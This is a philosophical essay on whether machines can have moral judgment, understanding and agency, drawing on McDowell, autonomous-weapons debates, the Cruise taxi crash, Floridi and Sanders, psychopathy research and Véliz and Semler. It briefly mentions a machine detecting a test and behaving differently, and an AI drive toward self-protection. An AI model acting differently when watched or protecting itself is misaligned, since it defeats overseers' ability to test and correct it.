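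The argument against fixed rules is convincing for the healthcare robot, but the argument against learned systems is less convincing now than when it was written. Graff writes that nobody can ask a neural network to imagine another person's point of view, but people now ask language models to do this every day. These models learn from text full of moral reasons, not just from labels, and a nurse could tell one that the new bread is safe and why that matters. The model's reply might be imitation, and we need experiments to find out how far its judgment carries over to new cases. But if a machine's replies could not count as evidence simply because it lacked a human upbringing, Graff's argument would no longer be about reliability.

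### The sociopathic soldier

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use uncodifiability against autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without a human controlling them. Their background is just war theory, which sets moral conditions for going to war and for fighting in one. They wanted an objection that better engineering couldn't remove. The legal scholar John Danaher lays out the first of their two arguments in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015):

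1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

Purves and his co-authors argue mainly for premise 2, citing McDowell among others. Danaher thinks premise 1 is weaker. With machine learning, programmers don't have to write moral principles, because they write a procedure for learning from cases and the machine arrives at its own way of sorting them. Engineers might also copy a human brain in silicon, which wouldn't require anyone to state a moral principle either.

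Danaher's objection succeeds because "codifiable" has two meanings. In McDowell's sense, a moral outlook is codifiable if somebody could state it as principles and apply them mechanically. In a much weaker sense, anything a computer does is codifiable, since it runs a program. A trained network is codifiable in the weak sense, but its program consists of arithmetic on millions or billions of numbers and contains no principle about civilians. Perhaps equations could also describe a soldier's neurons, but nobody would infer from this that the soldier was consulting a moral rulebook. McDowell's argument therefore doesn't exclude learned systems.

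As a fallback, Purves and colleagues suggest that moral judgment might need consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to adjust principles and judgments about cases until they fit together, and they doubt that a computer could have any of these. But a computer that lacked a necessary capacity would be unable to make moral judgments whether or not morality is codifiable.

Purves and colleagues' other argument is meant to hold even if an autonomous weapon would make fewer factual mistakes than soldiers do and carry out its decisions better. Danaher gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgment who selects the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine that does so 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues argue that decisions about life and death must be made for the right reasons, and the machine has none. They compare it to a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending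 itself against invasion. He spares civilians and uses no more force than the rules allow, but only because he likes following orders, and he doesn't care about the suffering of the people he kills. They conclude that anyone uneasy about sending him to war should be uneasy about sending the machine.

They call this a strong reason against such weapons, but say other reasons could outweigh it, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes. They also accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary landmine doesn't, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They add that it would still be better in another way, since it would spare civilians.

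Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons is preferable to real, non-ideal soldiers, who probably act for the right reasons but may not. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that self-driving cars sometimes face life-and-death decisions too, so the objection that Purves and his co-authors raise against autonomous weapons would also apply to these cars. They had hoped to find an objection that did not.

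The sociopath is disturbing partly because nobody knows what he would do under a worse commander. If we assume he will always obey the rules, the remaining complaint is that his actions lack moral worth, like those of Kant's shopkeeper. That complaint is reasonable, but a civilian in the line of fire would surely choose the 5% machine.

### What would exclude a machine that learns?

Anyone who argues that learned systems can't be morally sensitive has to identify something that moral sensitivity requires and these systems lack. Emotion is the most popular candidate. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that are indispensable to human moral decisions. Someone who has never felt humiliated would probably be slow to notice that a joke was humiliating. *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency*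 goes further and considers whether moral sensitivity depends on hormones, metabolism and the sense of one's own bodily state, and whether artificial processes could take their place. But even if humans need empathy to notice humiliation, a machine might learn to notice it in another way, from a million descriptions by people who were humiliated.

Upbringing is a less convincing candidate, since it is one way of acquiring a skill and there may be others. McDowell finds it remarkable that pupils can go on to new cases after seeing only a few examples and hearing a little about why they matter. A language model has seen far more examples and far more discussion of why they matter.

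A shared form of life is the most interesting candidate because it is supposed to explain why people generalize in the same way. Without one, a machine may well end up like the pupil who writes 1004. But this prediction about the machine's behavior could be false. If a machine continued moral patterns as thoughtful people do, even in strange new cases, its lack of a shared form of life would no longer be a reason to distrust its judgment, though it might still be a reason to deny that the machine cared about anything.

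A shared form of life also makes correction easier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes and so need to respond appropriately when humans blame them. That is an engineering requirement, and it seems possible to meet without giving a robot a human upbringing.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h), according to Smart Cities Dive, and stopped. It then tried to pull over, according to the chronology Cruise gave NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. The woman was pinned underneath, and the taxi dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

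Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was and had wrongly identified its own location and the part of it that hit her, so it carried on instead of making an emergency stop (Carrier Management, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), the car stopped after detecting a person but then classified the crash as a side impact, and so began to pull over.

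This looks like a failure of perception in the ordinary sense. The software had an appropriate response, the emergency stop, and didn't use it because it had the facts wrong. A human driver with excellent moral understanding might also have pulled over if she believed that another car had clipped her door.

But there was also a gap in the rules. According to Cruise's description of the defect, quoted by NHTSA, the car might try to pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed where it was. This could happen if a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path. Cruise recalled the software, which affected 950 vehicles, and announced an update that fixed the problem, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible because it clears the road, but Cruise learned of an exception when its car dragged someone along the street. The case illustrates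 Aristotle's point that even the best generalizations hold only for the most part.

Graff would presumably call the update an ad hoc repair. It deals with one kind of accident, and the next exception may look quite different. But the crash is poor evidence that no rule could have worked. A simple rule might have prevented the dragging: if a person was just in front of the car before a collision and the car can't detect where they are now, it must not move. The car could have followed this rule without locating the woman, as long as it registered that it had lost track of her.

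A driver who understood why hitting people matters wouldn't need that rule. Once she realized that she had hit someone and couldn't see them, she would stay put and get out to look, and she would hardly think about the blocked lane. This is close to what McDowell means by silencing. The car lacked moral understanding, which would have given it a second chance to avoid the harm after its perception failed. But the errors that Exponent found are enough to explain what the car did, so its lack of understanding is at most part of the explanation.

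The people at Cruise did have moral understanding, yet Fortune reported that in early communications with some regulators, the company disclosed only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, not that it had then dragged her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said this was partly because it had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company then cut 24% of its workforce (Koopman, 2024).

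## Can there be moral agency without understanding?

The Cruise taxi, which had no moral understanding, was not a moral agent in the full sense. Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that some machines already are moral agents in a less demanding sense, which requires no free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality".

Floridi and Sanders imagine two hospital carers, H and W, seen through a security camera. Both monitor patients, adjust the room temperature and revise their procedures after seeing which treatments work. Then H kills a patient and W cures one. One carer is human and the other is a machine, but the footage doesn't reveal which. Floridi and Sanders think that anyone who would call the human a moral agent on this evidence has to say the same of the machine.

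Most people would first want more evidence, such as whether H meant to do it. Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody can look directly into another mind, and that the killing is a moral matter whether or not H meant to do it. On their view, H's intentions matter for the later question of whether H is to blame.

### Levels of abstraction

The camera provides what Floridi and Sanders call a *level of abstraction*, a set of features that an observer can record. A car's owner might record where it is parked at night, a mechanic the state of the engine, and an insurer the market value. They describe the same car differently, and none of them is wrong. Whether something is an agent also depends on the level of description. At the chosen level, it must have three properties:

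- *Interactivity*: it and its surroundings act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a direct prompt from outside.
- *Adaptability*: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Their best illustration is MENACE, a device for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from matchboxes. It has one box for each of about 300 positions, and the coloured beads in a box stand for possible moves. The operator chooses a move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move the machine made. After a draw or a win, the operator adds beads of the same colours as those drawn, and eventually MENACE stops losing.

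An observer sees no learning in a single game, but over a whole tournament sees MENACE improve, so at that level it is adaptive and counts as an agent. But an observer who looks inside the boxes finds that only the beads change, while the rule of drawing one at random stays the same. At that level MENACE isn't adaptive, so it isn't an agent.

A *moral* agent, in this thin sense, is an agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil. It is a good one if it stays within a threshold:

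*f*(observed features) ≤ tolerance

For a spam filter, *f* could be the percentage of messages it misfiles. If the tolerance is 1%, a filter is morally good if it misfiles 0.5% and morally bad if it misfiles 3%. Humans use their own ethical judgment to set the tolerance. Someone also has to choose *f*, and a simple percentage gives the same weight to a lost newsletter as to a lost biopsy result. A thin moral agent needs no understanding, but people need it to decide whether the agent is good, just as the designers of an ethical car need to understand why children matter.

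Floridi and Sanders call an agent *accountable* if it is the source of something good or evil, and *responsible* only if it also deserves praise or blame. Oedipus tried not to kill his father but did, so he was accountable without being responsible. They say the same of a search-and-rescue dog, for which finding a missing hiker is a game. People can deal with an accountable machine by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it, as antivirus software repairs, quarantines or deletes a file.

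This separation is the most persuasive part of their case. Semler draws a similar line between acting wrongly and being to blame, and parents rely on it when they correct a toddler. Large teams build software using components other people wrote, and programs interact in ways nobody foresaw. If investigators can identify a machine as the source of a harm, they can start correcting the problem before they find someone to blame, and even if nobody is to blame.

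### A spam filter, a car and a language-model agent

A spam filter that learns from its user's corrections is interactive and adaptive. Its autonomy is less clear because it mostly responds to incoming email, but one that retrains itself overnight would count as autonomous. Floridi and Sanders classify such filters as agents, provided the observer can't see the algorithm.

A self-driving car is interactive and autonomous, and it can do far more harm than a spam filter. But if engineers freeze its software before it leaves the depot, nothing that happens on the road changes its rules. If the company uses recorded journeys to train the next version, the company and its fleet adapt, but the individual car doesn't. A car with frozen software is therefore not a moral agent even in the thin sense, while a spam filter that learns to hide newsletters is one. That is an odd result for a theory about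 sources of good and evil. Dropping the adaptability requirement would make the car a moral agent, but it would also make a traffic light with a timer and a button one.

A language-model agent exchanges messages and files with its surroundings, and it can work for hours after a single instruction. The numbers set in training usually stay fixed while it works, but the text it has read and the notes it has saved change what it does next, so a user sees it adapt. An engineer could describe it as a fixed rule applied to changing text, like the matchboxes, but hardly anyone could predict its behaviour from that description. The user's level is the practical one, and at that level the agent meets all three criteria.

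### Asking for a little more

If a spam filter can be a moral agent, the standard may be too low. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) builds on Floridi and Sanders but sets three stricter conditions. The robot must not be under anyone else's direct control. Its behaviour must be so complex that people have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm. The behaviour must also make sense only if the robot has a responsibility to somebody. A robot nurse could meet these conditions, although Sullins thought no existing machine was good enough. He allows the robot's intentions and beliefs to be merely apparent, because nobody can prove that humans have real ones either.

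The third question seems to make understanding a requirement again. Sullins writes that the robot nurse's programming must be complex enough that it "understands its role" in the care of the patient, but he also allows apparent beliefs. Apparent understanding is easy to produce when the job is to hand out tablets at eight o'clock, but much harder when the patient refuses them and has an overbearing family, as in Graff's example. How much understanding a robot needs to pass therefore depends on how unusual the test cases are, which Sullins doesn't specify.

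The German philosopher Catrin Misselhorn defends a basic kind of artificial moral agency that also depends on a machine's internal states. In her view, a machine can act for moral reasons in a basic sense if these states have the same function as the moral beliefs and pro-attitudes that make up a person's reasons on Hume's account. These "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" involve no experience and get their meaning from programmers and users. She does not hold such machines morally responsible.

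This rules out a robot that only looks considerate, but it leaves open how wide a range of behaviour the states must produce. The LADYBIRD vacuum has a state that stops it for ladybirds, and the same state could stop it for earrings. A person's concern for animals also leads them to lift a beetle out of the bath and to object when somebody else is cruel to a dog. If a machine's quasi-desire had to produce behaviour this varied, the machine would already have several of the abilities that Hills counts as moral understanding.

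### Companies

People already hold some agents responsible that aren't individual humans. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that firms, courts and states are agents because they represent how things are, represent how they would like things to be, and can act on both. Economists can't explain what a firm does without ascribing goals to it, which List takes as a provisional reason to think the goals are real. He regards a group agent as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

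A company's decisions can also differ from those of its members. Suppose a ferry company will fit a warning light to its bow doors if the danger is real, a light would remove the danger, and the company can afford one. Each of the three directors doubts a different claim, so all three oppose the light. But each claim has the support of the other two directors. If the directors vote on the claims separately and the company acts on the results, it will fit a light that none of them wanted.

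List gives the real example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List thinks that treating the company itself as responsible could have closed this gap, and that AI systems might bear responsibility in a similar way. He recognizes that the need to close a gap doesn't by itself justify holding something responsible, since nobody would blame a hurricane to close one. An AI system would have to be a moral agent as well as an agent with goals.

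Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reply that companies differ too much from AI systems to serve as a model. One important difference is that the ferry company employed people who could understand why drowning passengers is bad, and it could draw on that understanding when it made decisions. List notes that group agents are made up of humans, whereas humans typically only design and operate AI systems. Companies therefore show that a responsible agent needn't be a single person, but not that it can lack understanding.

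### Is "moral agent" just a new name for a source of harm?

The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson thinks that machines are not moral agents. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) explains that she distinguishes behaviour from action much as Hooker does, but holds that a machine has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own and so only behaves. On this view, calling a machine a moral agent is just saying that it causes harm.

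Floridi and Sanders come close to conceding this when they compare fixing a harmful machine to building higher banks along a river, which nobody considers a moral agent. They could answer that a river doesn't learn, whereas an adaptive machine might get round a fix, so people have to keep watching it. That is a real difference, but bacteria also evolve resistance to antibiotics, and doctors manage them without describing them in moral terms. Brey (2014) suggests calling artefacts with moral effects "moral factors", which would let investigators identify a machine's role in a harm without calling it an agent.

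Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, requires more of a moral agent. It must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. To know right from wrong, the agent has to understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic principles such as the one against intentionally harming people, notice which facts make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases. Someone with these abilities can work out that a rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

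A spam filter has none of these abilities. A language model can correctly answer questions about all four, because people have written so much about the concepts and clear cases involved, so Himma's list may exclude fewer machines than it seems to. It remains disputed whether correct answers show that the model understands anything. Himma also suspects that all these abilities require consciousness.

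Floridi and Sanders could accept all this as an account of *responsible* agents and point to toddlers and rescue dogs as agents of another kind. But these examples support their view less than they seem to. Adults correct a toddler partly because they expect her to develop moral understanding. Nobody expects this of a rescue dog, and people praise it mostly to train it.

Another worry is that almost any machine might count as an agent at the right level of abstraction. *Menace* is an agent to the tournament audience but not to whoever fills the boxes. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) presses this point by contrasting the user's level with the designer's. If a machine follows a fixed table that it can't modify, its designer can see that it isn't a moral agent, however it looks to users. Publishing the code could let users see what the designer sees, and it would be strange if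 that stopped the machine from being a moral agent.

Floridi and Sanders reply that some levels of abstraction are better than others for a given purpose, and that most things are not agents at any level. That avoids the charge that the choice of level is arbitrary. But after an accident, the purpose is usually to find out what somebody could have done differently, and the designer's level is better for that.

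### Psychopaths

Psychopaths are a human test case. They make plans, talk fluently and know the rules, but feel little empathy or guilt. If they don't understand why harming people is wrong, and it is still fair to hold them responsible, then even moral agency in the full sense may not require moral understanding.

Psychologists have mostly studied this by asking people to tell moral rules from conventions. Even young children tend to think that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders in British secure hospitals and found that the psychopaths did not draw this distinction. Surprisingly, they treated the conventions as moral rules. Blair suggested that they did so because they wanted to look reformed.

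Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove that incentive in 2012 by telling 109 prisoners in advance how many of the listed acts were wrong regardless of the rules, so that calling everything wrong would not help. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners identified those acts, although prisoners with stronger emotional deficits did somewhat worse. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found only a small link between psychopathy and unusual moral judgments.

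These studies cast doubt on the claim that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong, but they can't show that psychopaths appreciate moral reasons. A prisoner could sort the acts correctly by remembering what other people disapprove of. Psychopathy is also a matter of degree, so people who are completely blind to moral reasons, like the psychopath in philosophers' arguments, may be rare or nonexistent.

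Philosophers disagree about whether such a person would deserve blame. Neil Levy, relying on the earlier evidence, argues that psychopaths know only that harming people is against the rules, and that it is unfair to blame them as if they knew more. Gary Watson thinks that psychopaths really can be cruel, and that others can judge them for it. But in his view, holding someone to account means making a moral demand on them, and psychopaths can't recognize that demand as more than pressure from other people.

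Matthew Talbert disagrees. A psychopath who hurts someone for fun knows that it hurts and does not treat the pain as a reason to stop. Talbert thinks the victim can reasonably resent this, whether or not the psychopath could see that it was wrong.

Talbert's view seems plausible for psychopaths, though it depends on their knowing what suffering is. A defender of Levy might imagine that walking on grass wrongs the grass in a way that no human could ever detect. People who crossed a lawn would then show no contempt for it. But they would have no idea that the grass minded, whereas a psychopath knows that the victim does.

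### Which kinds of responsibility are left?

David Shoemaker's distinction between three kinds of responsibility helps to explain the dispute:

- *Attributability*: the action expresses the agent's character, meaning what they care about or are committed to. Others can admire or despise them for it.
- *Answerability*: the action reflects the agent's judgment about reasons, so others can ask them to justify it.
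- *Accountability*: others can appropriately resent the agent for failing to show them proper regard. Floridi and Sanders use the same word for merely being the source of good or evil.

Attributability is the easiest kind of responsibility to have without moral understanding, since a person can be cruel without seeing what is wrong with cruelty. Answerability is partly possible without it, because a psychopath can explain why he robbed someone but can't properly weigh the reasons against it. Shoemaker thinks accountability requires a capacity for regard that psychopaths lack, but if Talbert is right, a kind of accountability is also possible without moral understanding.

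A self-driving car has none of the three, because it cares about nothing and makes no judgments about reasons. A language-model agent is a better candidate for attributability, since it can have stable tendencies, such as refusing to lie. But a short instruction can make it play a liar in a story, so some of its tendencies belong only to a role it is playing. Only tendencies that persist across many roles could plausibly count as its character.

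In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that being a product of engineering undermines a robot's autonomy, and therefore its responsibility, whatever capacities it has. This seems too strong. Behdadi and Munthe point out that humans don't choose their genes or upbringing either, so a rule that excludes machines because they were designed may exclude people as well. But parents can't directly edit what their child cares about, and the more precisely engineers can do this to a machine, the stronger the objection becomes.

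A language model will also answer when asked why it did something, but this counts as answerability only if the answer is connected to what produced the action.

Accountability is the least likely of the three. Even on Talbert's view, the machine would have to know that its victim was suffering and judge that this didn't matter. A planner that gives pedestrians zero weight has made no such judgment. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* adds that it is hard to understand what holding a robot responsible could mean in practice. The manufacturer could switch it off or have it print an apology, but it is hard to see why the injured person should care about the apology.

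### Which disagreements are about words?

Behdadi and Munthe suspect that people in this debate use different concepts of moral agency and disagree less than they think. That seems right about Johnson on one side and Floridi and Sanders on the other when they discuss a spam filter. Both sides can agree that the filter learns and can do harm, and that nobody should blame it, but they differ about whether to call it a moral agent.

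The choice of word could still have practical effects. Floridi and Sanders welcome the thin sense partly because it lets people "stop the regress of looking for the responsible individual". Manufacturers might also welcome an end to that search, since it could lead to them. We would have to study investigators to learn whether calling machines moral agents makes them give up too early, because a definition can't settle that.

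People who agree on every definition can still disagree about whether a psychopath's victim is right to resent him, whether a language model has any commitments of its own, and whether a machine without understanding can limit harm in situations nobody planned for. Behdadi and Munthe would rather stop asking what moral agency is and ask which human practices machines should take part in. But anyone deciding whether to include machines in the practice of blame would still need to know whether a machine can understand what people are blaming it for.

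## Does moral understanding require consciousness?

Someone who says "You're standing on my foot, and it hurts" is giving a reason to move. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) doubts that a being that had never felt pain would be responding to this reason, even if it moved straight away.

The doubt concerns phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences that feel like something to whoever has them. Véliz focuses on sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and argues that a being without it can't understand what it means to hurt someone, and that moral agency requires this understanding. Véliz concludes that algorithms aren't moral agents because they feel nothing. Véliz admits that nobody can prove that algorithms feel nothing, but adds that nobody can prove it of rocks either.

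### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Philosophers usually discuss zombies to work out whether consciousness is something beyond the physical body. Véliz argues that a zombie would not be a moral agent even if it gave to charity, betrayed its friends and apologized afterwards. Algorithms are partly like zombies, since they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail but feel nothing about it.

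Véliz first considers autonomy. Arpaly had listed eight meanings philosophers give the word, and Véliz sets six of them aside. One is managing without help, which isn't enough for moral agency because tornadoes do it too. Another is being true to oneself, which isn't necessary because a person who copies everyone else is still a moral agent. That leaves governing oneself and responding to reasons, and Véliz thinks algorithms do neither. Some American for-profit colleges find customers with software that looks for people in poor areas who have clicked on adverts for payday loans. The software can't question whether it is right to prey on these people, or leave for more ethical work. Even a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is only following an instruction. The shopper's aching arms give it no reason to help, because it has no desires and doesn't know what aching arms feel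 like.

Véliz also thinks accountability takes a sense of what it is like to be harmed. Accountable beings recognize other people's moral claims, and others can blame them if they ignore those claims. People considering an action imagine its effects and flinch if they remember similar pain, so sentience works as an "internal moral lab". They must have felt some pain, though not every kind, since someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labour. For a machine that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list with a number for how much each one counts, as they are in the self-driving car's planner.

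The most important objection Véliz considers is that any machine that behaves exactly like a moral agent is one. Véliz answers, first, that machines will probably never behave that well, because they follow proxies instead of moral reasons. A robot instructed never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but the robot would still be following a proxy. Second, if people treat machines as moral agents, those who built and deployed them may escape blame.

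Neither answer supports the claim about sentience. A philosophical zombie by definition does whatever a person would do, so it would vaccinate children even though it feels nothing. The trouble with proxies therefore comes from poor engineering, not a lack of feeling. The worry about blame is a good reason to be careful about *calling* machines moral agents, but it doesn't show that they aren't.

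Véliz also answers two objections about more advanced machines. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted that such systems would develop "drives", such as a drive to protect themselves, which might seem close to moral motivation. Véliz replies that human drives work through feelings, whereas a program's "drive" is a figure of speech for what its design leads it to do. The other objection is that today's algorithms fall short only because they aren't intelligent enough. She replies that intelligence doesn't determine what a system wants, and that psychopaths can be very intelligent and still lack moral emotions. She adds that even a program built only to play chess could switch itself off in protest if it found the game frivolous.

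Véliz's claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons has dated, because a language model can now refuse a task on stated moral grounds and change its answer when a user offers an argument. Véliz could reply that this isn't real persuasion because the model feels nothing, but the argument would then depend entirely on the claim that understanding requires feeling.

### Building a moral agent without feelings

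Semler rejects that claim. In Semler's thought experiment, philosophers and computer scientists are building a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. It can still have *access* consciousness, which means its reasoning and memory can use the information it takes in. Semler considers four capacities that moral agency requires and argues that the team could build each of them.

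The first is intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, though she relies on it when she packs her passport for Zurich. Desires are harder because wanting something often does have a feel. But Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any particular feeling about it, and her underlying desire to share her knowledge may have no feel either. Some theories define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler objects that if satisfying a desire *causes* pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the desire.

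The second capacity is having moral concepts, such as wrongness, equality and pain. Semler sets a fairly high standard for this, requiring at least the ability to recombine concepts, so that someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Pain is the difficult concept for the robot. Equality is not a problem because it has no characteristic feel. Sandpaper does have one, but people can know what sandpaper is without ever touching it.

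The third is responding to moral reasons. The robot could detect pain from its signs in the nervous system, count it against an action and choose differently. Véliz would say that it must also feel moved by the reason. Semler replies that people often follow their reasoning without feeling moved, and that feelings can lead them to the wrong choice. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration wouldn't affect them. If we learned that feelings had played no part in someone's careful moral decisions, we wouldn't conclude that they had ignored the reasons.

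Semler describes moral understanding using Hills's six abilities, which involve following explanations, giving them and applying them to new cases, and says that none of them requires consciousness. Véliz would object most strongly to this claim, because a being that has never felt anything might correctly explain why hurting people is wrong without grasping the explanation.

### What Mary knows about pain

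Semler's main answer is that people have two concepts of pain. The first-person concept includes how pain feels. The third-person concept is the one a dentist uses when asking where it hurts. A robot with only the third-person concept could know that people want their pain to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations and how to fulfil them.

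The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argues that a robot can't grasp what "morally wrong" means without moral emotions. He compares a robot that lacks them to a blind person with a device that identifies the frequency of light from whatever she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw, but she can't grasp the connections between colours and moods, which depend on how colours look.

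Semler replies with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red, but they take it for granted that she already has the concept of red, so Rodogno's standard for having a concept seems too high. The blind person can also learn that blue calms people, and might work out that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. Semler considers it an open question whether a machine without emotions would misuse the word "wrong", and thinks nobody should settle it in advance.

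Mary's case may also support Véliz's view, though. Suppose Mary has read everything about pain but has never felt anything unpleasant, and on leaving her room she stubs her toe. She probably learns something, but she doesn't seem to have needed it to know that she shouldn't stamp on other people's toes. She already knew that they hate it, that they beg for it to stop and that some injuries are much worse than others, so never having felt pain would have been a poor excuse for stamping on somebody's toe the day before.

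It is less clear that she knew *why* it was wrong. Semler's robot knows that causing pain is bad, but that is the fact that needs explaining. If pain is bad because people want it to stop, the robot can grasp the explanation, since Semler allows that it has desires of its own. But if people want pain to stop because of how it feels, and that feeling makes it bad, the robot knows only that there is an explanation and what it is called. It would be like someone who accepts on a friend's word that factory farming is cruel without knowing what happens on the farms.

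A robot that cannot feel pain lacks part of the concept of pain, and may miss part of why hurting people is wrong, but it probably still has the part of the concept that obligations depend on. It could understand much of what is wrong with rigged elections and stolen wages. Its understanding would be weakest on cruelty, which is a serious limitation.

Véliz requires only a basic sense of what pleasure and pain are like. Semler doubts that this would help, because people can't extrapolate very far from their own feelings. Mel doesn't understand depression just because she has been sad, and a depressed friend could reasonably object if she claimed to. People also know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like.

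These examples are weaker than they look because everyone in them has felt something. People who don't know what octopus pain is like still assume it is unpleasant, and they know from their own lives what unpleasantness is. Nobody thinks that people born unable to feel physical pain are free to hurt others, but these people have been frightened and sad, so they meet Véliz's requirement too. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, which makes the claim partly speculative. Semler also says that defenders of a consciousness requirement must explain why only experience would do. That is a fair demand, and the best answer is probably that pain is bad because of how it feels.

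### Empathy and caring

Another argument for the consciousness requirement relies on empathy. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that empathy isn't necessary for moral agency, because autistic people lack it and still make moral judgments. Elisa Aaltola replied by separating cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what another person is feeling, from affective empathy, which means feeling it with them. On this account, psychopaths are good at cognitive empathy and bad at affective empathy, while the reverse is true of autistic people. Aaltola concludes that moral agency depends on affective empathy, which a non-conscious machine couldn't have.

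Semler answers that psychopaths may be bad moral agents, or may fail to be moral agents for some other reason, such as difficulty controlling their behaviour. The argument Semler is answering also relies on broad generalizations about two very varied groups of people. Everyone in both groups is conscious, so even a perfect comparison between them would be weak evidence about a being that isn't conscious.

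Semler also has to explain what would motivate the robot. Véliz follows Hume in holding that people need sentiments as well as beliefs to move them to act morally. Semler replies that if only feelings could motivate people, something like psychological egoism would be true, the view that everyone always acts for their own pleasure. Most philosophers reject that view. But Véliz's claim doesn't depend on egoism. A parent who runs to a crying child out of concern is moved by a feeling, but isn't trying to feel better.

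Semler's other reply is better. The robot could desire that other people are well off, and might even have more desires about others than about itself, because satisfying its selfish desires would give it no pleasure. This reply works on the popular definition of a desire as whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. A robot could then want people to be well off, although it would be strange to say it minded when they weren't.

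None of this makes existing machines moral agents. In the paper, Semler rules out cash machines, simple chatbots, animals and young children, and says there is a long way to go. In a podcast recorded in November 2025, *108. Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (Byford and Semler, 2026), Semler said that no existing AI system was "even close", and that the only sure way to produce a moral agent was to have a child and raise it. But on Semler's view, machines fall short because they lack the right mental states and can't really engage in moral reasoning. Researchers could therefore look for moral agency without first finding out whether a machine is conscious.

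### Work from 2026

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) offer the closest thing to a reply that year, citing Semler's view and going further. They start from John Rawls's idea that a person, for political purposes, is anyone with two "moral powers": a sense of justice and a conception of their own good. They argue that a machine could have both without being sentient, although they don't think any current system does.

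A sense of justice requires acting *from* principles of justice, not merely in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think Rawls was mainly worried about citizens who follow the rules only while it suits them. If so, the difference depends on whether someone would keep to the principles in other circumstances, rather than on feelings. Researchers can test this more thoroughly in machines than in people. For example, they could simulate a series of votes, putting the machine in the majority in some and in the minority in others. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a sophisticated machine might detect the test and behave differently.

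Reliability may be necessary for acting from a principle, but it doesn't seem to be enough. The sociopathic soldier who spares civilians because he likes following orders might spare them in every circumstance anyone could devise, as long as the orders stayed the same. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also suggest that a filter blocking forbidden actions could do part of the job that feelings do in humans. But such a filter could make a machine reliable without making it principled, just as guards who always stop a thief in time don't make him honest.

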